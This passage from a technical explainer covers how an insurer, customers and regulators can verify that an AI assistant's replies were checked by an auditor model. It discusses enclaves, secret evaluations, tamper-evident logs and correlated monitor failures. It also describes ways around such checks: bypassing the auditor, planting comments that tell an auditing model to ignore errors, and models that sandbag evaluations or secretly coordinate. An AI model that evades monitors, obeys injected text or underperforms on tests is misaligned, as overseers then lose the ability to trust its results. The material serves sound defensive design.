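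A fail-closed wrapper makes this attack pointless, because cutting the connection only stops the service. The fail-closed setting has to be part of the measured code, like the expected hash of M's weights. Adding G's verdict, or an error code, to the signed hash would also let the customer tell a checked reply from an unchecked one.

### Replies that left by another path

Attestations for individual replies can't prove that every reply was checked. A dishonest insurer could issue only genuine attestations by running two assistants and sending a question to the attested one only when the customer asks for proof.

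In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) writes that the parties to a claim about every action have to settle four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period that the claim covers, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Every reply is checked" leaves out nearly all of this. A testable claim would be that version 3 of G approved every reply sent through the chat window in September, according to the wrapper's log and the delivery records of the company that runs the chat platform. The stated scope of this claim excludes the letters department.

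For such a claim, Zhao allows the verdicts "supported", "contradicted" and "undecidable". One confirmed exception is enough to contradict it, if the log that should contain the missing approval is complete. Supporting it is much harder. Suppose the regulator reads only records that the insurer writes, and G really did check every reply in September. If there had also been one unchecked reply and the insurer had left it out, the regulator would see identical records. A rule that returns "supported" in the first case would also return it in the second, where the claim is false. So no reliable rule can return "supported" from those records alone, even with signatures, hash chains and outside witnesses.

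Zhao gives a constructed example in which an agent's signed log lists three emails and passes every check, while the mail gateway's log lists four. The mismatch doesn't prove that the agent sent the fourth email, because a person may have sent it from the same account.

Experiments support the need for a second record. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied harnesses, the programs that run AI agents and record what they do. The researchers made one harness falsify its record in 28 runs, leaving out a reply in half of them and inventing a sentence in the rest. The harness's own hash chain verified all 28 false records. They also kept a separate ledger of the messages between harness and model. In a later test, comparing records with this ledger caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. In a similar test, an AI model that read the records without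 the ledger noticed about half of the altered ones.

Records can be incomplete even when no one is being dishonest. In 19 of 28 runs, an unmodified version of the program SWE-agent saved records that left out tool calls the model had made. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

An attested wrapper can partly serve as a second writer. If its code is sound, the insurer can't make it omit a reply that passed through it. But its log won't include a reply sent from another machine, so the proof still applies. The second record has to come from a point that every reply passes through. A chat platform run by another company could provide that record, and the regulator could then check that each delivered message has a matching attestation.

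Another approach is to control every exit from the TEE. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi et al., 2026) describes CORDE, a system that shows users what an AI service passes on about them. Before the service sends a user's data to an outside recipient, such as a search engine, it has to record the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log that runs in a separate TEE. It sends the data only after the log confirms the entry.

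Each user's entries have consecutive numbers. When a user requests her records, her software sends a nonce, and the log signs it together with the latest number, n. If she receives every entry from 1 to n, none is missing. Before she sends any data, her software checks the public key of the log that the service writes to, because otherwise the provider could write to one log and show her another.

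CORDE doesn't log replies to the user, but an insurer could adapt it to do so. The wrapper would release a reply only after the log had stored G's verdict. The delay would be small. On 723 test tasks that called outside services, CORDE raised the average time by 0.44%, from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds. Each log entry took about 43 milliseconds, less than 2% of the time for a 2.5-second chat reply. The receiving server counted 13,402 requests, and each matched exactly one log entry. When Shiina and colleagues deliberately made log entries fail, the service didn't send the corresponding data.

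These guarantees hold only if data cannot leave through an unguarded exit. Shiina and colleagues point out that a TEE does not by itself restrict what software sends over the network or writes to disk. They wrote a checker that searches the agent's code for hidden exits, and it inspected 41,622 low-level statements in less than eight minutes. The checker doesn't cover the serving program vLLM, so users have to trust vLLM or rely on someone who has reviewed it.

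CORDE's log wouldn't cover a second copy of M on another machine. A customer can guard against this by using software that rejects any reply without a valid attestation. But the insurer usually supplies the chat window, and a dishonest insurer could supply one that skips the check. Regulators could pose as customers and verify the replies they receive. As with rechecked replies, about 300 randomly timed questions would probably catch at least one bypass if 1% of replies bypassed the auditor, provided the insurer can't recognise the testers. The test would cover only the channels the regulators tried.

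If M is a vendor's encrypted model, the vendor could release the decryption key only to a TEE whose measurement includes the wrapper and G. The insurer then couldn't run a second copy of M without the auditor, unless the decrypted weights leaked. This would support the claim that every reply from M passed through G. The letters department could still use a different model to write to customers.

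## Audits when weights, tests or records stay secret

Even if every reply from M passed through G, a relying party would still need to know how often both go wrong. For a closed model, an insurer usually learns this from somebody else's tests. Suppose an external evaluator has written 1,000 secret harmful requests and wants to know how many M refuses. If it sends them through the developer's API, the developer receives all 1,000 in plain text, and the evaluator can't be sure which model answered. If it asks for the weights instead, the developer has to hand over its most valuable files, which the evaluator could copy or lose.

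Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no external evaluator that has received a leading closed model's weights to keep a benchmark secret. Evaluators have relied on contracts and on promises not to log their requests. But test data can still leak by accident if stored requests end up in the training data for the next model. Trask and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues (2024), who found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. Open models don't have this problem, since the evaluator can download the weights and run the test in its own office.

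A developer and an evaluator can use a trusted execution environment (TEE), a machine that neither can look into. The developer loads the weights, the evaluator loads the test, and the machine outputs only the result.

### One machine for both secrets

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, worked this out as a protocol with three steps:

1. Prepare. If M is too large for the TEE, the developer sends an encrypted copy to a TEE that quantizes it. The hardware signs the hashes of M and of the smaller version, M′. This step is optional.
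2. Audit. A fresh TEE creates an encryption key and proves by attestation that the key belongs to it. The developer uses the key to send M′. The evaluator uses it to send T, the test program and questions, which it has agreed with the regulator. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox and releases a single overall result, v.
3. Inference. A TEE that serves customers fetches the signed audit result and hashes the model it is about to load. If the hash doesn't match the audited one, it stops.

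In the audit step, the hardware signs the triple

$$\big(H(M'),\; H(T),\; v\big)$$

and the TEE publishes it in a public log. The regulator's part matters because a hash of a secret test doesn't show whether the test was any good. A customer who sees v has to trust that somebody competent read T.

The protocol has six goals. The evidence must identify both the model, including its code, and the approved version of the audit. The weights and the test must stay secret. Outsiders must be able to look up the hashes and check how the TEE's software was built. No session may leave data behind for the next one, so each runs in a new virtual machine with empty memory. Customers must be able to verify individual replies.

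Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Llama 3.1 8B in an Amazon Nitro Enclave and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave couldn't use a GPU and had little memory, so they quantized the model to 4 bits. The table leaves out the summarisation benchmark.

| | Enclave, 4-bit | Same number of cores, no enclave, 4-bit | GPU, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
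| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper's figure of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU is for an ordinary processor outside the enclave. Using the enclave more than doubles that, to about 48 times. The sums are still small, since a test that needs 200,000 tokens would cost $11.60 instead of 24 cents. Time is the bigger problem, because the same test would take 30 hours instead of 17 minutes. Schnabl and colleagues expected a GPU with a confidential mode to reduce the overhead to about 5 times, and later measurements on NVIDIA's H100 and B200 suggest that it would be far lower than that.

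The signature from the prepare step shows only that M′ came from M. It doesn't show that the audit of M′ is a valid approximation for M, although Schnabl and colleagues say the step lets a developer deploy the full M while convincing others of this. In their tests, the full-precision model answered 7.5 percentage points more questions correctly than M′, though the two gave toxic replies at similar rates. If M fits into a confidential GPU, the evaluator can test M itself.

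Releasing only one number can also mislead the evaluator. The enclave's score of 51.4% rises to 57.4% if one leaves out answers that the scoring program couldn't parse. An evaluator that received only the lower figure, and couldn't read the replies, might conclude that the model lacked knowledge when the problem was partly formatting. The evaluator has to anticipate parsing failures and write the test program to count them.

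In the prototype, both sides must also trust Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several makes of TEE, so that each relying party can choose which attestation to believe. This makes the result more credible but increases the risk to the secrets, because every additional machine holds both the weights and the test, and one broken TEE is enough to leak them.

### From the test report to the customer's reply

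Suppose the audit took place in August, and in October a customer asks the insurer's assistant about a burst pipe. The insurer serves M in a TEE, which returns the reply y to her question x, together with a signed statement that contains

$$H(M) \,\|\, x \,\|\, y \,\|\, v$$

Her app checks the signature and the measurement of the serving program, then looks in the public log for an audit with the same H(M) and v. If it finds one, the model that wrote her reply is the one the evaluator tested. She can also keep the signed statement. If M gives her dangerous advice despite a good score, she can show the statement to the regulator as an example of what the audit missed.

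After any change to the weights, the hash no longer matches, so the developer needs a new audit after each update. A hash that still matches after the model's behavior has changed is more dangerous. If H(M) leaves out the system prompt, a customer whose model had one of the safety-disabling prompts that Zhu and colleagues tested would still see August's good score. The evaluator therefore has to test M with its system prompt, and the hash has to cover both.

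A perfect match also does not show how far the test results generalise. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately underperform in evaluations, and the same weights could behave differently in a recognisable test than with customers. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results mean much outside the settings tested (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

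### Certificates for closed software

G may be closed as well. Earlier, G's vendor had to show its source code to an audit firm before the insurer could learn anything about it. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, a different paper from the Cambridge one despite the name, replaces the firm with programs that run in a TEE. An attestable build links the hash of the source code S to the measurement of the finished program, and another TEE runs automated checks on S and signs the verdicts. Leaving out the build settings and some other fields, the two statements are

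$$\big(H(S),\; m_G\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \big(H(S),\; c,\; v\big)$$

where m_G is the measurement of the compiled G, c the settings of the checks and v the verdicts. The insurer compares m_G with the measurement in the running G's attestation and confirms that H(S) is the same in both statements. It then knows that the running program came from source code that produced these verdicts, although nobody outside the vendor has read a line of it. Only the compiler and the checking tools have to be open to inspection.

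The checks could include a search for known security flaws, a review by an AI model or the verification of a mathematical proof. Some are much stronger than others. A proof can establish a property under its stated assumptions, but fuzzing, which feeds a program many unusual inputs, shows only that nothing failed during that run. The same construction works for closed weights, with a benchmark as the checks, the score as v, and an open-source server that hashes the weights as it loads them.

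Imamura points out that a developer can run many audits and show only the favourable ones. This has happened with ordinary benchmarks. Trask and colleagues recount a finding by Singh and colleagues that one leading company tested 27 private variants of a model on the public ranking site Chatbot Arena and published the best. If 27 equally poor models each had an independent 5% chance of passing a test by luck, the probability that at least one passed would be

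$$1 - 0.95^{27} \approx 0.75$$

Imamura proposes that relying parties specify the checks they require instead of accepting whatever the developer presents. That stops a developer from choosing an easy test, but not from retaking a required one with new variants. The settings of the checks are public in this scheme, so the developer can also rehearse in private. A secret test, as in Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, makes rehearsal much harder. A log that listed every audit when it began, including those whose results never appeared, would reveal the retakes.

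Because of attacks such as TEE.fail, Imamura recommends that a neutral third party, such as a cloud company, host the TEEs that issue certificates. If the chip maker later revokes the firmware that was in use, the certificate becomes invalid and the developer has to repeat the audit. The prototype runs only a syntax check and Bandit, a tool that looks for security flaws in Python code, inside an Intel SGX enclave on Microsoft's cloud. It produces the signed audit statement but doesn't test the rest of the chain.

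Each of these schemes has its own protocol, and a realistic audit may combine several, with different parties owning the weights, the code and the test. *Cove*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, offers reusable building blocks so the parties don't have to establish a new chain of trust for every combination. Its examples are inference from a model with attested capabilities, confidential benchmarks, and capability checks between two parties. The open-source implementation runs on Intel TDX, and the demonstration covers the confidential benchmark from start to finish.

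### Google DeepMind's pilot

In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (27 August 2026), Isaac, Messing and Lum announced tests of a closed Google model with questions that Google couldn't see. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes two evaluations, one after the other.

| Party | What it brought | What it couldn't see |
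|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The weights and inference code of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | The prompts and the model's replies |
| AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing | The first evaluation, with unreleased prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons | The weights |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | The second evaluation, with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context | The weights |
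| OpenMined, a non-profit | PySyft, the software that manages the exchange | |
| Google Cloud | A machine with an H100 GPU in confidential mode | The contents of protected memory |

A TEE alone wasn't enough for this. Each side normally reads the software that will run and checks its measurement before sending its data, but Google's inference code is also a trade secret, and an evaluator may want to hide how it scores replies. Trask and colleagues let each side black out the sensitive parts of its code. Software in the enclave then checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an agreed list, such as a function that adds two arrays of numbers, and that none of these functions can send data out. The code runs only after both sides approve it. Whoever starts the machine has one extra power, to switch it off.

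The announcement gives no scores, so it is evidence that such a test is possible, not that the model is safe. The pilot still goes further than a 2024 trial of PySyft by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, because two evaluators and a large developer entrusted real secrets to the same machine. The 2024 trial used only the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public dataset.

The company hosting the machine is the weak point. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to break the secrecy, and that even a provider who physically inspected the memory couldn't recover the data. TEE.fail and DDRop contradict this for the server processors they attacked, since the researchers needed no help from the chip maker. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model, so the evaluators depended on it to keep its own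 staff from tampering with the machine. It seems unlikely that anyone at Google would mount such an attack to get a set of benchmark prompts, but the risk is harder to dismiss for the government and cybersecurity tests that Isaac and colleagues hope to attract. Imamura's neutral host would end the evaluators' dependence on Google, but Google would then have to send its weights to another company's data centre and accept the same risk.

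An insurer that buys Gemini through Google's cloud can't verify that the replies it receives come from the tested weights. That would require attested inference. Ansari found that Google's model API didn't offer it in September 2026.

### Auditing models that read private records

A regulator may have questions that benchmarks can't answer, such as whether the insurer's code blocks a reply when G is down, or whether a developer trained on customers' conversations. The answers are in source code and logs that the owner won't publish. A language model in a TEE could read them and report only its conclusion. Such an auditing model differs from a safety auditor like G because it examines records after the event instead of live replies.

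Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, describes a system of this kind from ARIA, a British government research agency. A regulator's software sends a question to the auditing model, which can list, search and read the insurer's files. The only permitted answers are "true", "false", "unsure" and "error", and a fixed filter blocks anything else. A dishonest regulator could still extract a secret piece by piece by asking, for example, whether the first bit of a key is 1. Rowstron therefore limits the number of questions. Four possible answers carry at most 2 bits, so a session of 40 questions leaks at most

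$$40 \times \log_2 4 = 80 \text{ bits}$$

The limit of 80 bits per session is too low to reveal a 256-bit key, but four sessions allow up to 320 bits, so the insurer also has to limit how many sessions the regulator gets.

Before the session, the insurer hashes every file and signs the list. Both sides also sign a hash chain of the auditing model's requests and the insurer's answers, much like AEX's chain of reply chunks. If the insurer changed a file during the session, its hash would no longer match the list and the audit would stop. The regulator receives a signed verdict for each question. The auditing model's reasons go into a report that only the insurer can decrypt, in case the insurer later has to defend itself in court.

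Rowstron tested the system on the published code of 21 computer-science papers, treating the code as private, and asked it whether the code implemented the paper and whether the code had produced the paper's results. When given the wrong paper, the system answered "no" to both questions for all 21 sets of code. When given the right paper, it gave five unexpected answers out of 42, which Rowstron judged to be correct after looking at the code. Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes.

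The other three questions were about the code's completeness, quality and cryptography. The answers shouldn't depend on which paper the system received, but 18 of the 63 (29%) changed. Rowstron describes this as under 20%, which is correct as a share of all 105 answers. A regulator should be wary of one-word verdicts on matters of judgement.

The experiment also provides little evidence about secrecy in practice. Rowstron's computer had no suitable TEE, so the software imitated one. The auditing model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, ran at Google. If the code had been private, Google would have received whatever the model read. Rowstron regards this as a temporary compromise until providers of the strongest models offer confidential inference. A smaller open model could run inside the TEE today but would probably make more mistakes.

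### The auditor in a box

A related design, the auditor in a box, puts an open-weight model in a TEE and lets it carry out only a plan that both parties have signed. The plan lists the inputs, the outputs and every step of the computation, including the exact prompts. Two companies that distrust each other would negotiate it much as they would a contract. If the plan allows only a yes or no as output, ordinary code can enforce that limit whatever the model writes. Each run would then release at most one bit, and a weekly check at most 52 bits a year.

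The model will sometimes raise a false alarm, so the accused party has a fixed time to appeal, either by adding context or by proposing a further question whose answer would clear it. The appeal is decided in the same TEE, under prompts that both parties have signed, so neither can use it to extract data or widen the investigation. A public ledger records each appeal and its outcome. It would show a series of rejections if a company kept trying different wordings until one passed, rather than the occasional correction expected from an honest company.

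Appeals may not correct a model's wrong accusations. The evidence against an accusation may never have been written down, and a model that misread the records may also misread the appeal. Supporters are therefore too optimistic when they argue that the model can be oversensitive because a wrong accusation always has some evidence against it.

One proposed use is to monitor customers' conversations for misuse. Some business customers insist that a provider delete their conversations at once. The provider can then check each message as it arrives, but it can't notice a series of harmless-looking questions that together add up to a dangerous one. Under the proposal, the provider keeps the conversations encrypted with a key that only the TEE holds:

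1. The provider submits a monitoring question, and the model in the TEE compares it with a published policy. A question about biological weapons might pass, and one about political opinions would fail.
2. If it passes, the model applies the question to the decrypted conversations.
3. A filter removes results that would identify people, and a last check compares the output with the policy before the provider sees it.

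An insurer whose customers mention their illnesses could verify a limit on what the provider looks for. But the conversations would no longer be deleted, so a broken TEE could expose them, and the insurer couldn't tell customers that nobody keeps their data.

### False records, misleading texts and unseen machines

An auditing model can only assess the files it receives. Rowstron's hashes prove that the insurer didn't alter those files during the session, but not that it uses the same files in production. The insurer could prepare a clean copy of its code for the audit.

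The problem is easier when somebody outside has the original. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) considers a funding agency that scores proposals with a secret model and a secret rubric. The agency records a hash of each proposal as it arrived and another of the cleaned text that the model read. An applicant who suspects that the agency dropped a page can compare the first hash with that of her own file, and an appeal board can repeat the cleaning and compare the second. The insurer's logs can't be checked this way because nobody outside the insurer has a copy. One suggestion is to have the TEE query the company's machines directly instead of relying on data that the company submits. That makes it harder for the company to supply a staged copy, although it still controls the machines.

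The files may also contain text written to mislead the auditing model, such as a code comment that tells it to ignore errors. Bicakci's system strips hidden text and invisible characters, looks for phrases that resemble instructions, and lists what it finds in a report that accompanies the score. Rowstron accepts that no filter can reliably keep such text out, since the model has to read the files, and relies on deterrence instead. The insurer signs the list of files, including the misleading one, before the audit begins, so even if the cheating succeeds, the signed list is evidence against the insurer. That evidence could matter in court, but only if someone becomes suspicious and forces the insurer to open its files.

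Open weights make this kind of attack easier. Both parties need to inspect the auditing model, so either can practise on its own copy until it finds a text that works. A closed model would be harder to practise on, but the party that didn't choose it might fear that it leaks secrets through its verdicts, for instance by raising a false alarm whenever it detects a certain training method. A panel of five models from companies in five countries, deciding by majority, would make such leaks harder, since three of the models would have to cooperate.

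No check inside the TEE can show what happens outside it. A developer could prove every week that one training run used no personal data while a second run, on machines not disclosed to the auditing model, did. The proposed solution for the auditor in a box is to have a human evaluator visit periodically. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has already placed a tester inside Anthropic. The evaluator could look around, decide what to ask and turn those questions into signed plans that run between visits. On each return, the evaluator would confirm that the plans are still connected to the systems in use and search for activity that they don't cover.

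This gives the regulator some evidence about the rest of the company, but as with any ordinary inspection, its strength depends on how much the evaluator gets to see and how long the company has to prepare. The evaluator also has to see some of the secrets that the TEE would otherwise protect, and only a confidentiality agreement prevents that person from revealing them.

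## Arrangements that mix locations

An insurer might rent M from a provider, run G in a TEE in a cloud company's data centre, and keep the chat software in its own cluster. Each part comes with different evidence, so the insurer has to work out what it can claim about the whole service.

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose giving such combinations three grades, each from 0 to 3. They designed this method in September 2026 for audits of AI agents, but it can also apply to G auditing M.

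| Grade | Who controls the auditor (P) | What the auditor shares with the audited system (S) | What the evidence is (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The audited party itself | Model, prompts, tools and hosting | The audited system's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Some components, such as the tools | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party pays | Neither vendor nor tools | Signed records in a log with outside witnesses |
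| 3 | An organisation that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | As for 2, with models from several vendors and a fixed program that verifies the important checks | Records made under attestation or with proofs of inference |

The E grade depends on the strongest tampering that the evidence can withstand. At grade 1, the audited agent can't alter the record, but the operator, host or provider can. At grade 2, nobody can rewrite a record unnoticed once it is in the log. At grade 3, nobody can fabricate a record before it enters the log either, as long as the chip's keys are safe.

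If either vendor won't disclose what its model is built on, S can be at most 1. The result for the whole audit is the lowest of the three grades:

$$g = \min(P, S, E)$$

### When the auditor fails with the model

G is useful only if it catches M's mistakes. Suppose a claims document contains a hidden instruction telling M to promise a payout. If G belongs to the same model family, the trick that fools M will probably fool G too. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models used as judges favour models similar to themselves, and that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

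Let p_A be the probability that M misses a fault, p_B the probability that G misses it, and ρ the correlation between the two misses. Then

$$\Pr[\text{both miss}] = p_A p_B + \rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}$$

If each misses 10% of faults and the misses are independent (ρ = 0), 1% of faults get past both. If the misses always coincide (ρ = 1), 10% get past both, and G adds nothing.

To explain where the correlation comes from, Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a model from reliability engineering, which uses it for safety systems with backup parts. Let D be the set of components that M and G share. Each shared component c makes both of them miss a fault with probability γ_c. When no shared component fails, each misses it independently with probability q. The probability of a shared failure, γ_D, and each one's overall miss rate, p, are

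$$\gamma_D = 1 - \prod_{c \in D}(1-\gamma_c), \qquad p = \gamma_D + (1-\gamma_D)\,q$$

and the correlation follows from them:

$$\rho = \frac{\gamma_D(1-q)}{p}$$

Suppose M and G each miss 100 of 1,000 documents that contain hidden instructions. For two models of the same family, Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that 90% of the misses have a shared cause, so γ_D is 0.09 and ρ is about 0.89. Both models then miss the same 90 documents. M misses about 10 more for unrelated reasons, and G catches nearly all of those. G therefore catches only 9.9% of what M misses, whereas an independent auditor would catch 90%.

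The paper's best-known figure comes from the same calculation. In its example, a company's internal audit team checks an AI agent that handles purchasing. The team uses a second agent from the same model family and reads the provider's logs. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that an internal team reports 60% of what its agent finds, so the audit reports

$$0.6 \times 9.9\% \approx 5.9\%$$

of the faults that the purchasing agent missed. This applies to hidden instructions and to duplicate invoices with altered payment details. The audit finds nothing at all when an operator has rewritten the logs or when the two agents have secretly coordinated, because the model assumes that ordinary logs leave no trace of either.

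Both inputs are assumed rather than measured. If the shared part of the misses ranges from 80% to 95% and the reporting rate from 40% to 80%, the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. The result also leaves out anything the team's own people would find. The comparison between arrangements is more useful than the figure. In the model, replacing the second agent with one from a different vendor, with different tools, raises its catch rate from 9.9% to 50.9%.

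### What more auditors add

An insurer could also run several auditors and take a vote. If every pair has correlation ρ, n auditors are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of items.

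These models already came from different vendors, so buying G from another company reduces shared failures but doesn't remove them. Some inputs are hard for every model. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that their formula ignores this, since it gives a correlation of zero whenever two systems share no components.

How much extra auditors help depends on why their failures are correlated. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a replication of their work by Taiko Toeda, who showed that the same pairwise data also fit a model with no shared failures, in which some faults are harder to catch than others. If nine auditors each miss 10% of faults, all nine miss 4.64% of faults in the shared-failure model, but only 0.94% in the varying-difficulty model. Results from two auditors can't show which model is right, because both models give the same result for a pair.

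Kohli's nine judges, with an average error rate of 32.5% and a correlation of 0.391, allow a rough test of the shared-failure model. Under that model, all nine would be wrong on about 16% of items. If difficulty instead follows the kind of distribution Toeda used, all nine would be wrong on about 5%. The actual figure was 5.1%. This suggests that extra auditors help more than the shared-failure model implies, though much less than independent auditors would. Judging sentences differs from checking replies for safety, so the insurer would have to repeat the measurement with its own auditors.

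M and G can also fail together because they read the same source. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated three reviewers that shared a faulty source of evidence and approved an action if two of them agreed. They approved 97.3% of unsafe actions. Changing the models behind the reviewers reduced this only to 96.8%, while giving them separate sources reduced it to 6.72%. The simulation's rules largely determine these results, but the insurer can have the same problem. If M and G both look up a customer's cover in the same outdated database, G will approve M's wrong answer regardless of who made G.

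### Why the lowest grade counts

The argument for using the lowest grade is that someone who wants to hide a fault can choose where to hide it. Suppose a regulator appoints and pays an auditor that uses models from several vendors, but the auditor reads only logs that the operator can edit. The grades are 3 for the appointment, 3 for the models and 1 for the logs, which average 2.3. An operator who rewrites the logs escapes detection however good the rest of the audit is, so the lowest grade is a better warning than the average.

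Ghanem and Al-Bander tested this within their own model. They calculated the detection rate of every combination of grades for the kind of fault it detects worst, then put grades and detection rates on a common scale. Averaging the grades overstated the detection rate in 92.2% of the 64 combinations, taking the lowest grade overstated it in 26.6%, and multiplying the grades overstated it in 15.6%. But multiplying understated the rate in 34.4% of combinations, compared with 23.4% for taking the lowest. They prefer the lowest grade partly because it shows which part of the audit is weakest.

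*EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026), a draft IETF standard, uses a similar rule for hardware attestation. It defines a message in which a verifier reports on a device made of several components. The overall status can be no better than that of the worst component. The message also contains the separate results, so a relying party can see what lowered the status.

The separate results matter because audits with the same grade can perform very differently. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, audits with grade 1 have worst-case detection rates from 0% to 51.6%. The best is done by an internal team that uses different vendors' models and attested records. It does better than some audits with grade 2, although its rate falls to 30.6% under a less favourable assumption about those models. An outside firm that uses the audited system's own model family detects only 8.9%.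 Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore require auditors to publish all three grades.

The rule can give too low a grade when the weak part has nothing to do with the claim. Suppose the insurer claims only that customers' text stays on attested machines, and G is a copy of M with the same prompts, tools and hosting. S is then 0, and so is the overall grade, even though the models' shared blind spots don't affect where the text goes.

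Digital identity guidelines from NIST, the US standards institute, had a similar problem. A single level of assurance covered both how carefully an agency checked who a user was and how securely that user logged in. As NIST explains, an agency that wanted secure logins also had to collect sensitive information about its users, even if it didn't need to know who they were. NIST (2017) replaced the single level with separate ones for identity checks, logins and the messages that pass login information between organisations.

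Ghanem and Al-Bander's scheme avoids part of this problem, because E counts only the records that the auditor's conclusion depends on. The insurer could extend the idea by grading each claim separately and omitting any grade that is irrelevant to whether the claim is true. If the regulator checks M's identity by comparing hashes, S is irrelevant, because no second model is involved. For a claim of good behaviour, all three grades matter. The insurer would have to justify each omission, because otherwise it could omit a grade just for being unfavourable.

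### Untampered but incomplete records

A high E grade doesn't guarantee that a record is complete. For example, G's attested verdict on only the first part of a long reply still gets a 3. Ghanem and Al-Bander keep completeness out of the grades because a record can be complete but false, or genuine but incomplete. Under their rule, a record that doesn't state its scope can support conclusions only about the observations it contains, whatever its grade.

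Simple checks can miss changes. The firm that hashed thousands of public web pages found that 298 had changed between two readings. A check that compared only lengths would have missed 294 of them, because their length stayed the same. Similarly, an insurer that only compares the number of replies in its log with the number on a vendor's invoice could miss changes to the replies themselves.

### The insurer in four configurations

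The grades below treat the insurer as the audited party because it is responsible for the service. They assume that M and G come from different vendors with different tools, and that both vendors disclose what their models are built on. A separate team in the insurer's company runs G unless a vendor does. G blocks a reply if its check fails. Attested programs run in another company's guarded data centre. They hash their weights and settings as they load them, and sign a statement tied to each reply.

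For each claim, the table lists who has evidence beyond the word of a party they might doubt. The insurer might doubt a supplier, and the customer and the regulator might also doubt the insurer. No arrangement can establish that M always behaves well, so the last column shows whose test results apply to the copies in use.

| Configuration | P, S, E | Identity of M | Execution of G | Coverage | Data handling | Good behaviour |
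|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M and G at external APIs | 2, 2, 1 | Nobody | Nobody | Insurer, in part | Nobody | Neither M's nor G's |
| External M, G in the cluster | 1, 2, 1 | Nobody | Insurer | Insurer | Nobody | G's, for the insurer |
| External M, attested G | 1, 2, 1 | Nobody | All three | Insurer | Nobody | G's, for all three |
| M and G both attested | 1, 2, 3 | All three | All three | Insurer | All three, in part | M's and G's, for all three |

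The lowest grade is 1 in every row, although the evidence differs greatly between rows. Attesting G raises E to 3 only for claims about G, and M's identity still rests on the provider's records. Attesting both programs raises E to 3 for the whole service, but P keeps the lowest grade at 1 because the insurer still controls its own auditor. If the regulator appointed and paid an outside organisation to run G, with enforceable access, the lowest grade would be 2, the grade for S.

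*When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) lists what a statement of assurance between organisations should contain, including the thing assessed, the method, the period, the result, the assumptions and the limits. A published sentence can't cover all of this, but it should at least make clear who vouches for what.

#### Both at external APIs

The insurer's software can show that it sent every draft to G's vendor and received "send" before the customer saw the reply. It can't show that the vendor ran G. The vendor's records give the regulator some evidence against the insurer, but a customer has nothing to check. Two other companies have also received her text, and only contracts limit what they do with it. If one company supplies both M and G, it is checking its own model, and P falls to 1 at best. The strongest sentence the insurer could truthfully publish is something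 like this:

> According to our own records, we sent each chat reply in September 2026 only after our vendor's safety filter returned "send". We rely on our suppliers' word for which models they ran.

#### An external model and an auditor in the cluster

The insurer now knows which version of G ran and how it was configured. It can also keep the provider's API key inside G's gateway, so that other programs can't use that account to reach M. The regulator has to take the insurer's log on trust. The provider's invoice would help with coverage, since it includes a count of the replies that M wrote. A large gap between that count and G's log would need an explanation. The invoice wouldn't reveal letters that another department wrote with a different provider's model.

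A witnessed log would raise E to 2 for claims about G. The overall grade would still be 1 because of P, but worst-case detection in Ghanem and Al-Bander's model would rise from zero to about 31%. That estimate leaves out records that were false from the start, such as "checked, send" entries that a script writes while G is down. When Ghanem and Al-Bander add fabrication of this kind, worst-case detection drops to zero for every combination with E below 3. A regulator who suspects the insurer should therefore give the witnessed log much less credit than one who worries about later editing. The insurer could publish this:

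> According to our own log, version 3 of G approved every chat reply in September 2026 before we sent it, and our provider states that M wrote the drafts.

#### An external model and an attested auditor

A customer can now check for herself that G approved her reply, and the regulator can repeat the check later. G's measured code could also fetch the drafts directly from the provider, as an attested router does, so that its signed statement would identify the server each draft came from. Neither the customer nor the regulator would learn which weights ran on that server. If the attested program calls an outside classifier, the execution claim again depends on trusting whoever runs the classifier.

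The regulator still can't confirm that every customer got a checked reply. But the provider's invoice is more useful here than in the previous arrangement, because the insurer can't invent entries in G's attested log to make the totals match. The insurer can drop "according to our own log" from its sentence:

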